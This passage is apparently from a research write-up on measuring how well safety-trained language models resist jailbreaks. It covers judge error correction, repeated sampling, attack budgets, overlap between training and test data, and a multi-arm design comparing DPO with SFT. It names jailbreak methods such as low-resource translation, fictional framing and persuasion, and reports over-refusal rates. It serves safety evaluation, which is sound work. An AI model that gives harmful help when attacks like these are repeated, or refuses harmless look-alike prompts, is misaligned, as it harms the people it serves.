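where n is the number of attempts made, N is the number of interest, and a comes from the fitted curve. If the ASR after 100 attempts is 60% and a is 0.4, the estimate for 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.4 × 0.1⁰·⁴ = 84%. In their tests, estimates for 1,000 attempts based on 100 were wrong by 1.7 points on average. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as exact, was wrong by 12.0 points. It assumes that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed.

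### Judge errors that differ between checkpoints

A judge's errors affect an ASR through two rates. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it wrongly labels harmful. For a single attempt per request,

measured ASR = TPR × true ASR + FPR × (1 − true ASR).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models both have a true ASR of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured ASRs are still 14 points apart:

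Model A: 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 46%

Model B: 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 60%.

Training could cause such a difference by changing how a model writes. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) found that changes in formatting reduced judges' reliability more than changes in meaning did, and noted that formatting habits differ between models. If DPO leads to longer answers or more lists than SFT does, the judge may make different errors on the two checkpoints.

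Judges disagree more about some models than others. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a test of multi-turn jailbreaks, two judges gave ASRs about 30% apart for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a case in which the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku an ASR of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%, while a ChatGPT judge gave them 64% and 36%.

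*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked judges against 6,642 human labels. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses to direct requests and 58% of Gemma-27B's. These figures understate how accurate judges are in ordinary use, because the sample contained only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which excluded most plain refusals, and those are easy to classify. But the 13-point difference in the judge's accuracy on the two models is a problem for any comparison of them.

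False positives also accumulate over repeated attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a model that never gives a harmful answer would have a measured ASR of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% after 100 attempts. In one test from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on sampling many responses had the highest reported ASR but the lowest after correction for false positives.

The best remedy is to have people label a random sample of responses from each checkpoint under each attack, including responses that the judge called harmless. The researcher can then estimate both error rates and correct the ASR for a single attempt:

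true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For the two models above, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 50% and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 50%. Small samples make the correction imprecise, especially when TPR and FPR are close.

Agreement between judges is a poor substitute for human labels. Bin Safi had eight judges grade the same 900 responses from Gemma-3-12B. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, agreed with the reference judge on 78.0% of the responses but labeled none as compliant, while the reference judge labeled 128 as compliant. The agreement was high because most responses were clear refusals.

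All eight judges also gave Qwen2.5-7B a higher compliance rate than Gemma-3-12B, by 0.8 to 6.6 points. Human labels, weighted to represent the full set, put the rates at 27.1% for Qwen and 28.2% for Gemma. The human samples were too small to show which model is safer, but they don't support the judges' ranking.

### Evasive and incoherent answers

A model that doesn't refuse hasn't necessarily given harmful help. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. Its attack success rate was 96.0% when they counted every response without a refusal phrase as a success, but 2.7% when a judge model also considered how specific and convincing the response was. In 31 of the 50 final Vicuna responses they reviewed, the model had only translated the request back into English.

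Bin Safi's judges therefore sorted responses into refusal, evasion, compliance and gibberish. The boundary between refusal and evasion depends heavily on the judges' instructions. For example, a model asked how to steal card data might explain how to protect it, which could be labeled as either. Three decisions about such cases and about how to combine labels raised the non-refusal rate from 42.3% to 58.7%, while the compliance rate hardly changed (21.8% and 22.0%). The choice of judge affected compliance much more, with rates from 1.0% to 24.8% for identical responses from Qwen. Reporting both rates shows whether judgments differ over what counts as refusal or over what counts as compliance.

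The treatment of incoherent answers can matter as much. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), GPT-4o graded a Llama-3-8B-Instruct model's responses to harmful prompts in Swahili as safe (88), unsafe (129) or invalid (94). The ASR depends on whether the invalid responses stay in the total:

Included: 129 / (88 + 129 + 94) = 41%

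Excluded: 129 / (88 + 129) = 59%.

Excluding incoherent answers can leave two checkpoints scored on different prompts, and counting them as refusals makes a damaged model look cautious. It is better to keep every prompt in the total, count incoherent answers as failed attacks, and report their number separately. If a DPO checkpoint has a lower attack success rate but many more incoherent answers, the training may have damaged the model rather than made it safer.

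### Fixed prompts or attacks built on each checkpoint

A fixed set of adversarial prompts gives every checkpoint the same test, but the results depend on where the prompts came from. *SoK* built attack prompts using some models and tried them on others. On average, prompts from the PAIR attack worked 1.34 times as well on the new models as on the originals. For CipherChat, which encodes requests, the ratio was 0.14. Prompts built using an SFT checkpoint would therefore be poor for comparing it with a DPO checkpoint, and fixed prompts should instead come from people or a third model.

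Attacks adapted to each checkpoint are a better test of what a determined attacker could do, provided that the effort is equal. Each checkpoint should face the same number of search steps, starting points and target responses, with the same help from other models and the same stopping rules. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues found that changing such settings reversed the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna. At first, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request had an ASR of 64%, and DeepInception, which uses a fictional story, had 32%. When both attacks were limited to five responses per goal, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and DeepInception rose to 66%. The rewriting attack also went from five starting points to one, so the limit on responses may not explain the whole reversal.

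Identical attack settings can still make a comparison unfair if the researcher chose them because they worked well on SFT models. Each checkpoint should get the same budget for trying different settings. The judge that guides the search should also differ from the one that scores the results, because a search can find responses that its own judge wrongly scores as successful jailbreaks.

### Direct requests and harmless requests

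Comparisons should report the ASR on direct requests, the ASR under attack and the change between them (ΔASR), and should allow as many attempts at each direct request as the attack gets. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 50 responses from Llama-2-7B-Chat to each of 160 unmodified requests at a very high temperature, and at least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the most effective of 17 jailbreaks on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreaks' apparent effectiveness could come from repeated attempts.

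Repeated direct requests may also reveal differences that a single attempt misses. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 direct requests once each, and none succeeded. When they sent each request 100 times at an ordinary temperature, at least one attempt succeeded for 50% of the requests according to the model judge, and for about 42% according to an informal manual check.

Preference training may make refusals harder to overturn by raising their probability from, say, 99% to 99.99%. Researchers could test this easily, without any jailbreak, by repeatedly sampling responses to harmful requests from SFT and DPO checkpoints. Over 100 independent attempts, a model that refuses 99% of the time has a 63% chance of failing to refuse at least once, compared with 1% for a model that refuses 99.99% of the time.

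Each ASR should also be reported with an over-refusal rate, and the harmless prompts used to measure that rate should include some written in the style of the attacks. In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, the model trained only on harmful adversarial prompts would have passed an over-refusal test made up entirely of harmless direct requests.

If one checkpoint has a lower ASR than another but more over-refusal, the two scores don't show which algorithm is better. The researcher can save several checkpoints from each training run and compare the ASRs of those with similar over-refusal.

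### Templates, system prompts and sampling

A chat template is the set of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. Each checkpoint should use the template it was trained with. For released models, this may mean using different templates. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that a valid comparison doesn't always require identical procedures, giving the example of a test of toxic speech in Canada, which needs separate versions for English and French. In a new experiment, the simplest solution is to train both checkpoints with the same template.

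Giving two models the same system prompt can widen the gap between them. *SoK* added a safety reminder to the system prompts of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. Under one attack, this cut Llama's ASR by 96% and Mistral's by 16%. Under another, based on persuasion, the reductions were 94% and 1%. A comparison should therefore test models both without a system prompt and with the one the developer plans to use.

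Temperature and maximum response length should be the same for both checkpoints. Chouldechova and colleagues note that *HarmBench* measured lower ASRs when models wrote longer responses. They suspect that the judge's errors vary with length, since adding text to a harmful answer rarely makes it harmless. But a short limit can cut off a response that opens with a warning before it reaches the harmful part.

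*The Great Pretender* (2026) cites work by Fraser and colleagues, who found that random sampling and trivial changes to the test caused surprising variation in the safety scores of fine-tuned models. Repeating the whole test on the same checkpoint measures this variation separately from variation between training runs.

### When the safety data overlaps with the test

A model trained on jailbreaks like those in the test has an advantage that comes from its data, as with the DAN templates in *WILDTEAMING at Scale*. If only the DPO checkpoint was trained on such jailbreaks, this advantage will look like an effect of DPO.

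Overlap can take three forms, which need different checks.

1. **The same wording.** A program can search for word sequences that appear in both the training and test prompts, as Lambert and colleagues did for Tülu 3. This misses paraphrases. "How do I break into a house?" and "Explain how burglars get indoors" have no sequence in common.
2. **The same request in different words.** Embeddings can find the training prompts closest in meaning to each test prompt, and a person can check the borderline cases. For adversarial prompts, the search should also use the original request, because the disguise may hide the similarity.
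3. **The same kind of attack on a different request.** This requires sorting the training prompts by jailbreak method. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping whole jailbreak styles out of training.

The search has to cover the SFT data, the preference pairs, the reward model's data and the prompts used in reinforcement learning. Before training, the researcher can remove the matching examples from every condition. If the checkpoints are already trained, the researcher can instead remove any test prompt that matches either checkpoint's training data and score both on the rest. It also helps to score the overlapping prompts separately, because if DPO's advantage appears only on those prompts, it may not extend to unfamiliar attacks.

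### The benchmark-exposure experiments

Developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for overlap. *SoK* used two experiments to test whether newer models resist jailbreaks better because they trained on HarmBench. The first used new harmful goals, filtered to remove any that resembled HarmBench goals in wording or meaning. The second fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on HarmBench. The table gives average ASRs over the same 13 attacks, calculated from the paper's results.

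| Models | HarmBench | New goals |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B | 60.0% | 58.7% |
| The same models fine-tuned on HarmBench | 32.1% | 32.6% |
| o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.8% | 22.8% |

The two newer models led the original pair by 40.2 points on HarmBench and 36.0 points on the new goals, so memorising HarmBench's requests could explain only a small part of their lead.

But fine-tuning on HarmBench also lowered the ASR on the new goals by 26.1 points, almost as much as the 27.9 points on HarmBench itself, so the benchmark worked as general safety data. A good score on new goals therefore doesn't rule out exposure, because a model that had trained on HarmBench would do well on them too. Fine-tuning closed 69% of the gap on HarmBench and 73% on the new goals. The remaining 12.3 and 9.8 points are better evidence that something other than exposure made the newer models more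 robust.

The paper lists the same 13 ASRs for the fine-tuned Mistral on HarmBench and the fine-tuned Qwen on the new goals, which is probably a copying error. The results that don't depend on either column still show a large benefit, with Qwen's ASR falling by 20.4 points on HarmBench and Mistral's by 18.2 points on the new goals. The general finding probably holds, but the exact averages are unreliable.

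The choice of models matters too. *SoK* describes Qwen2.5 as older than HarmBench, but Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, several months after the benchmark, so its developers could have trained on HarmBench. o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were the most robust of the newer models, while DeepSeek-v3 and Qwen3-235B, also newer than HarmBench, had average ASRs of about 62% on it.

Finally, the filter removed overlap between goals but not between attacks. Five of the 13 attack methods date from 2023, before any of the newer models came out, so the models' developers may have trained against them. Testing for that exposure would require attacks invented after the models were trained.

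## Designing and analysing the experiment

None of the studies described so far trained all the model versions needed to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the safety data. A researcher can answer most of the questions by training seven versions, each several times.

### Seven arms from one base model

An arm is one version of the training in an experiment. The seven arms here all start from the same base model.

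| Arm | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| A | SFT on general data | None |
| B | SFT on A's data plus safety examples | None |
| C | Same as A | DPO on general pairs |
| D | Same as A | DPO on general and safety pairs |
| E | Same as B | DPO on the same pairs as C |
| F | Same as B | DPO on the same pairs as D |
| G | Same as A | SFT on the prompts and chosen responses from D |

C, D and G continue from A's checkpoint, while E and F continue from B's.

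C and D need the same number of pairs, so C has extra general pairs where D has safety pairs. Otherwise D would also train for longer. B has the same problem because it adds safety examples to A's mix. If these make up 12% of B's data, B trains for about 14% longer than A, unless the researcher gives A the same number of extra general examples.

The general data has to be free of safety material, regardless of how its source labels it. In the DPO mix that Chang and colleagues used, 14,534 of the 378,301 pairs reuse a safety prompt from SFT word for word, so the mix would be unsuitable for arm C.

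G trains on all of D's prompts and chosen responses, both general and safety-related. If it uses the same batch size and number of passes as D, it makes the same number of updates. The chosen responses to harmful prompts should be refusals worth imitating, or G will be at a disadvantage.

### What each comparison shows

Suppose the attack success rates are 60% for A, 22% for B, 55% for C, 24% for D, 26% for E, 18% for F and 31% for G. These values are invented.

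| Comparison | Difference in ASR | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|
| G − D | 7 points | The benefit of DPO over SFT with the same prompts and chosen responses |
| C − D | 31 points | The benefit of safety pairs for a model without safety examples in SFT |
| E − F | 8 points | The benefit of safety pairs for a model that already had safety examples in SFT |
| A − B | 38 points | The benefit of safety examples in SFT |
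| A − C | 5 points | The benefit of a general DPO stage |
| B − E | −4 points | The effect of a general DPO stage on safety learned in SFT |

A published comparison of A and D would attribute a 36-point drop in ASR to DPO. G shows that further SFT on the same prompts and chosen responses would have lowered the ASR by 29 points, leaving 7 for DPO. Those 7 points still combine the effect of the algorithm with the effect of the rejected responses, which only D is trained on. Separating the two effects would require the extra DPO model described earlier, whose rejected responses are badly written refusals.

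Comparing B with E tests for the pattern in Tülu 3, where safety scores fell after a DPO stage that was not designed to improve safety. In the example, the general DPO stage makes the safety-trained model slightly worse but improves the model that had no safety examples.

The seven arms can't show whether DPO's advantage over SFT depends on the safety pairs, because DPO might also beat SFT on general data alone. Testing this requires an eighth arm, H, which continues from A with SFT on the prompts and chosen responses from C. If H had an ASR of 58%, DPO's advantage would be 58 − 55 = 3 points without safety pairs and 31 − 24 = 7 points with them.

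### Tuning both algorithms equally

DPO and SFT both require tuning the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, but DPO also requires tuning β, so a researcher who tries every combination of settings gives DPO more trial runs. A fairer comparison gives each algorithm the same number of runs, say twelve, with settings drawn at random from sensible ranges.

Researchers should use the same rule to choose the settings for both algorithms. For example, they could pick the model with the lowest ASR among those that refuse no more than 5% of harmless requests and keep their scores on general skills. The prompts used for this choice should not appear in the final test. C, E and F can then use the settings chosen for D, so that the DPO arms differ only in their data.

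The researcher should discard the trial runs and retrain the models with the chosen settings and new seeds, because a winning score is partly luck. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) repeated fine-tuning many times with different seeds and found that the best model scored well above the expected score of a single run.

Differences in training length can also distort the comparison. *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025) found that DPO did worse than SFT on a small model, OPT-350M. But SFT ran for two full passes over the data and DPO ran for less, which the paper gives as a likely reason. A researcher can check for this problem by training a little longer with each algorithm and seeing whether the ASR still falls.

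### More than one dose of safety data

An algorithm's advantage may depend on how much safety data is used in training. Similarly, Vennemeyer and colleagues report gaps between methods that grew with the amount of fine-tuning.

A small dose of about 2,000 safety pairs and a large one of about 50,000 would cover much of the range in published experiments. C is the zero dose for both, so the second dose adds only two arms, another D and another G. If G is worse than D at the small dose but matches it at the large one, DPO's main advantage is that it needs fewer safety examples. If the gap persists, more examples may not make up for the choice of algorithm.

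Both doses should have the same proportions of direct requests, adversarial prompts and harmless look-alikes, with general pairs making up the rest so that the total stays constant. The small dose should be a random sample of the large one, redrawn for each repeat and used for both D and G, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky selection of 2,000 pairs.

### The smallest useful version

The smallest version that compares the algorithms has three arms: A, D and G. Adding C also gives the effect of the safety pairs.

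The compute figures from Chang and colleagues give an idea of the cost. For a model with 1 billion parameters, SFT took 17.0 hours of time on one H200, a data-centre chip made by Nvidia. DPO took about 12.8, and generating and judging the test responses took about 1.9. If G's second stage costs as much as DPO, one repeat of each design takes:

Seven arms: 2 × 17.0 + 5 × 12.8 + 7 × 1.9 = 111 H200-hours

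Three arms: 17.0 + 2 × 12.8 + 3 × 1.9 = 48 H200-hours.

Those runs used a full SFT mix of 866,138 examples, so a smaller mix would take less compute. A public SFT checkpoint could replace A and save its training time, but most such checkpoints were already trained on safety data, and developers usually release only one run.

To save money, it is better to drop experimental arms than to use a much smaller model. Chang and colleagues also trained models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, and these failed to refuse 78% and 70% of adversarial prompts on average, compared with 49% at 1 billion. When a model answers most jailbreaks whatever its training, a comparison has little room to show a difference.

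### How much jailbreak resistance varies between runs

Two training runs of the same recipe can differ in robustness by several points. Chang and colleagues measured this variation with 150 models of 1 billion parameters each. They began with DataDecide, a public collection of models pretrained on 25 datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset. They then put each of the 75 base models through the same SFT and DPO twice, changing only the order of the examples. The SFT data included the Tülu 3 safety examples.

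Every model answered each of 3,212 adversarial prompts 20 times, and the WildGuard classifier labelled which responses were refusals. A model's mean vulnerability is the average share of its responses that were not refusals, leaving out incoherent ones. The table shows how much each factor contributed to the differences between models.

| Source of variation | Share of variance | 95% interval | Standard deviation |
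|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | 49% | 12% to 70% | 3.5 points |
| Base model (the particular pretraining run) | 32% | 16% to 59% | 2.7 points |
| Post-training seed | 19% | 11% to 37% | 2.1 points |

The shares are corrected for the judge's errors, but the standard deviations use its uncorrected labels. The judge, WildGuard, often labelled refusals as compliance, so its average vulnerability of 52.8% was well above the roughly 27.8% estimated from human labels on a sample of responses.

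The shares also depend on the judge. With Qwen3Guard, another classifier, the base model had the largest share (49%), followed by the post-training seed (28%) and the pretraining data (23%). The intervals are too wide to say which factor matters most, but all three matter under either judge.

Comparisons based on one model per condition are unreliable. When Chang and colleagues compared two pretraining datasets using one model from each, the result contradicted the averages of all six models per dataset 23% of the time. They still disagreed 15% of the time when the averages were at least 2 points apart.

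All seven arms share a base model, so the variation from pretraining largely cancels in comparisons between them. The remaining standard deviation in this study would be about 2.1 points. But the cancellation works only if the algorithm has the same effect on every base model, and it may not. In *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal* (2026), DPO after safety SFT raised a Llama model's score on harmful prompts from 92.8 to about 96, but lowered the score of ALLaM, an Arabic model, from 92.3 to about 88, and that of a small Qwen model from 92.8 to about 86. To make a claim about DPO in general, a researcher should repeat at least the main comparison on a second base model.

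### Replacing one safety dataset with another

Chang and colleagues also changed the safety data while keeping the algorithm fixed. They replaced all 110,800 safety examples in the SFT mix with the same number from five other public sources, including PKU-SafeRLHF, BeaverTails and two collections from Nvidia. Each version contained 52,123 refusals of harmful prompts. The other 755,338 SFT examples and the DPO stage stayed the same.

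With the new data, the models' mean vulnerability to the adversarial prompts fell from 49% to 25%. The researchers had expected it to rise, since the old data included many prompts from the same source as the test. Vulnerability also fell for models pretrained on two other datasets, from about 52% to 36% for one and 38% for the other.

The drop of 24 points is more than ten times the standard deviation between post-training seeds, so chance variation between runs can't explain it. The size of the effect is less certain because of the judge. Human checks found that 76% of the responses WildGuard called non-refusals were correctly labeled after training on the new data. For the old data, the figure was 53% across all 25 pretraining datasets, or 75% for the one used here, based on only ten such responses. Multiplying each rate by these figures gives a rough correction:

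With 53% for the old data: 0.49 × 0.53 − 0.25 × 0.76 = 7 points

With 75% for the old data: 0.49 × 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.76 = 18 points.

Matching the number of refusals did not make the models equally robust. The old data included 225 harmful responses and refusals of 10,087 harmless prompts, while the new data had neither. The two datasets also differed in their prompts and in how the refusals were written, and the experiment can't show which of these differences mattered. In the seven-arm design, arms D and G therefore have to use the same safety examples, not just the same number of them.

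Changing the safety data also changed which jailbreaks worked. For two models from the same pretraining run, the correlation between their vulnerabilities on individual prompts fell from 0.985 with the same safety data to 0.558 with different data. Nearly all of the extra disagreement came from WildJailbreak prompts, where the correlation was 0.390, compared with 0.821 for human-written jailbreaks from HarmBench. Only the old data included WildJailbreak training examples, which is consistent with this pattern. The data would therefore seem to matter much more in a comparison that used only WildJailbreak prompts than in one that used only the HarmBench jailbreaks.

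### How many runs each arm needs

The number of runs per arm depends on how much the ASR varies between runs and on the smallest difference worth detecting. Write σ for the standard deviation between runs and Δ for the difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the usual 5% significance level, each arm needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For a difference of 5 points:

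If runs vary by 4 points: 2 × 7.84 × 16 / 25 = 10.04, so 11 runs per arm

If runs vary by 2 points: 2 × 7.84 × 4 / 25 = 2.51, so 3 runs per arm.

Doubling σ quadruples the number of runs needed, before rounding. The formula slightly underestimates this number because it assumes that the researcher already knows σ. With a t-test, which estimates σ from the same runs, the numbers rise to about 12 and 4. With three runs per arm, the test would have a power of only about 64%, even when runs vary by 2 points. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) explains these calculations for reinforcement learning and warns that error rates can be wrong when the data don't meet a test's assumptions.

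Both values of σ are realistic. The post-training seeds in the 150-model study gave a σ of 2.1 points on average over all the adversarial prompts, but individual test sets vary more. When Chang and colleagues ran DPO three times from one SFT checkpoint, changing only the seed, refusal rates differed by up to 6.3 points on WildJailbreak and 7.6 on a set of harmless prompts. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a standard deviation of about 4.4 points between fine-tuning runs of a 35B model. It calculates that 90% power would require about 11 runs per arm to detect its largest effect, 6.3 points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. That study didn't measure jailbreak resistance, but its calculation shows how quickly the number of runs needed grows as effects get smaller.

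Too few runs can hide a real difference. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) compared training methods with five seeds each and found no significant difference in one test environment. With fifteen seeds, its method was significantly better than every alternative. The researchers estimated by simulation that the power to detect a 1.5-fold difference was 33% with five seeds, 69% with ten and 84% with fifteen.

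A pilot study can estimate σ, but three runs of a single arm are not enough. If their standard deviation is 2 points, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 1 to 13 points. Three runs of all seven arms narrow the interval to about 1.5 to 3.2 points, if the arms vary equally and independently.

With 12 repeats, the seven-arm design would take about 1,300 H200-hours and the three-arm design about 580. With four repeats, they would take about 450 and 190.

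### Why more test prompts do not replace more runs

Testing a model on more prompts gives a more precise estimate of that model's ASR, but reveals nothing about how another run of the same recipe would have turned out. Suppose runs vary by 4 points and the true ASR is 20%. With 400 randomly chosen prompts, the measured ASR has a further error of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 2 points. The total error in the estimate for the recipe is then:

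One run, 400 prompts: √(4² + 2²) = 4.5 points

One run, 4,000 prompts: √(4² + 0.6²) = 4.0 points

Ten runs, each with its own 400 prompts: √((4² + 2²) / 10) = 1.4 points.

The last two options need the same number of test responses. With a single run, even an unlimited number of prompts can't bring the error below 4 points. In the 150-model study, random variation in the sampled responses had a standard deviation of only 0.15 points, so collecting more responses would have barely reduced the error.

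A statistical test that treats each of the 4,000 responses, or each checkpoint saved during a run, as independent would therefore greatly overstate the evidence. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) takes the training run as the unit of replication and treats checkpoints from a run as repeated measurements of it. The simplest analysis uses each run's ASR as one data point. A mixed model with separate random effects for runs and prompts can use the individual responses without counting them as extra runs.

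### Sharing checkpoints and seeds between arms

A researcher can save runs by organising the experiment in repeats. Each repeat trains A and B once with new seeds, then branches C, D and G from that A, and E and F from that B. If A happens to be unusually robust in one repeat, C, D and G will probably share some of that extra robustness, and much of it will cancel when the researcher subtracts one result from another.

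If ρ is the correlation between two arms across repeats, the variance of their difference is

2 × σ² × (1 − ρ).

With σ = 4 and ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the difference is 4 points, compared with 5.7 for independent runs, so detecting a 5-point difference takes about 8 repeats instead of 12. The analysis has to calculate the difference within each repeat and then average the differences, because treating the arms as independent would lose this gain in precision.

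Training A once and running DPO from it ten times takes less compute than repeating the whole recipe ten times, but the result would apply only to that one SFT checkpoint.

Sharing a checkpoint reduces noise more reliably than sharing a seed. Chang and colleagues repeated a pretraining run twice with its original seed, data and starting weights. After identical post-training, the models' vulnerability to individual prompts had a correlation of 0.844, barely higher than for models with different seeds (0.814) and far below that for models that shared a finished base model (0.985). The runs diverged because tiny differences in how the chips add numbers grew during training. Post-training was much more repeatable. Two runs with the same base model, data and seed produced models that were jailbroken by almost exactly the same prompts.

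Even in post-training, a shared seed helps only if it produces the same order of examples. C and D have different data, so the same seed could shuffle their common pairs differently. To avoid this, the researcher can fix one order for D, then make C by replacing each safety pair with a general one. G can use D's order unchanged.

Changing the seed must also vary the same things in every arm. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026), changing the seed reshuffled the data for SFT but not for DPO, because the DPO program always read the examples in the same order. The DPO runs therefore varied less than they would have with reshuffling, which made DPO's effects too easy to detect.

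### Estimating main effects and interactions

C, D, E and F form a factorial design with two factors, safety examples in SFT and safety pairs in DPO. The main effect of a factor is its average effect over both levels of the other. Using each letter for the arm's average ASR, the invented values give:

Safety pairs: [(C − D) + (E − F)] / 2 = (31 + 8) / 2 = 19.5 points

Safety examples in SFT: [(C − E) + (D − F)] / 2 = (29 + 6) / 2 = 17.5 points

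Interaction: (C − D) − (E − F) = 31 − 8 = 23 points.

With an interaction this large, the main effects are misleading on their own. The main effect of safety pairs is 19.5 points, but a model that already has safety examples would gain only 8 points from the pairs. The separate differences, C − D and E − F, are more useful.

Part of the interaction may come from the choice of scale. E already has a low ASR, so the safety pairs have less room to reduce it. In log-odds, they improve C by 1.35 and E by 0.47, a ratio of about 3 to 1 instead of 4 to 1. The interaction is smaller but still there, though in other cases it could disappear or change sign. A researcher should report results on both scales and say in advance which one the main conclusion will use.

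The algorithm and the safety pairs form another factorial design, made up of H, G, C and D:

Algorithm: [(H − C) + (G − D)] / 2 = (3 + 7) / 2 = 5 points

Interaction: (G − D) − (H − C) = 7 − 3 = 4 points.

Interactions take many more runs to detect than main effects. With n independent runs per arm, the standard errors are σ / √n for a main effect, σ × √(2 / n) for the difference between two arms, and 2σ / √n for an interaction. If the standard deviation between runs (σ) is 4 points, the formula used earlier shows that detecting a 5-point effect takes 6 runs per arm for a main effect, 11 for a difference between two arms, and 21 for an interaction. Most researchers could not reliably detect the 4-point interaction in the example, and a non-significant result would provide little evidence about whether it exists.

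Seven arms allow 21 pairwise comparisons, and a researcher who tests all of them is likely to find a significant difference somewhere by chance. Before training starts, the researcher should choose one main comparison, normally G − D, and treat the rest as secondary. The researcher should also specify in advance which differences would be too small to matter. If the 95% interval for G − D runs from −4 to 6 points, for example, the experiment hasn't shown that the two algorithms are equally good.

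### What to publish

Other researchers can check the match between the arms only if they know exactly what went into each one. The following would let them do so:

- the exact version of the base model, and which checkpoint each arm continued from
- the data for every arm, in training order, with a label for each safety example and a list of any rows removed from the general data
- counts of refusals, adversarial prompts, harmless look-alikes and each kind of preference pair
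- the code, software versions and settings, including how the software averages the loss and what each seed controls
- every tuning trial, including the failures, and the rule for choosing the winner
- the weights from every run, not only the best one
- the result for every run and prompt, with the judge's label and any human labels
- the analysis plan, with its date and a list of later changes.

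The exact version of the base model matters, and the documentation may name the wrong one. Before their main experiment, Chang and colleagues tried to reproduce a released OLMo 2 model, starting from the weights named in its documentation. Their copy matched the original less closely than expected. They compared weights and found that the developers had started from a different branch of the same repository. A new copy trained from that branch matched much more closely. A researcher who trusted the documentation could have unknowingly compared two algorithms on different base models.

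They published their code, the weights of their post-trained models and the judge's label for each prompt. They withheld the models' responses and identified prompts by number and source, so the release contains no harmful text. In their list of predictions, they also recorded which ones failed and a case in which they broke their own rule. They had planned to stop if the reproduction of OLMo 2 missed its target on any test set. It missed on one, by about as much as results differed between their own seeds, and they continued and explained why.
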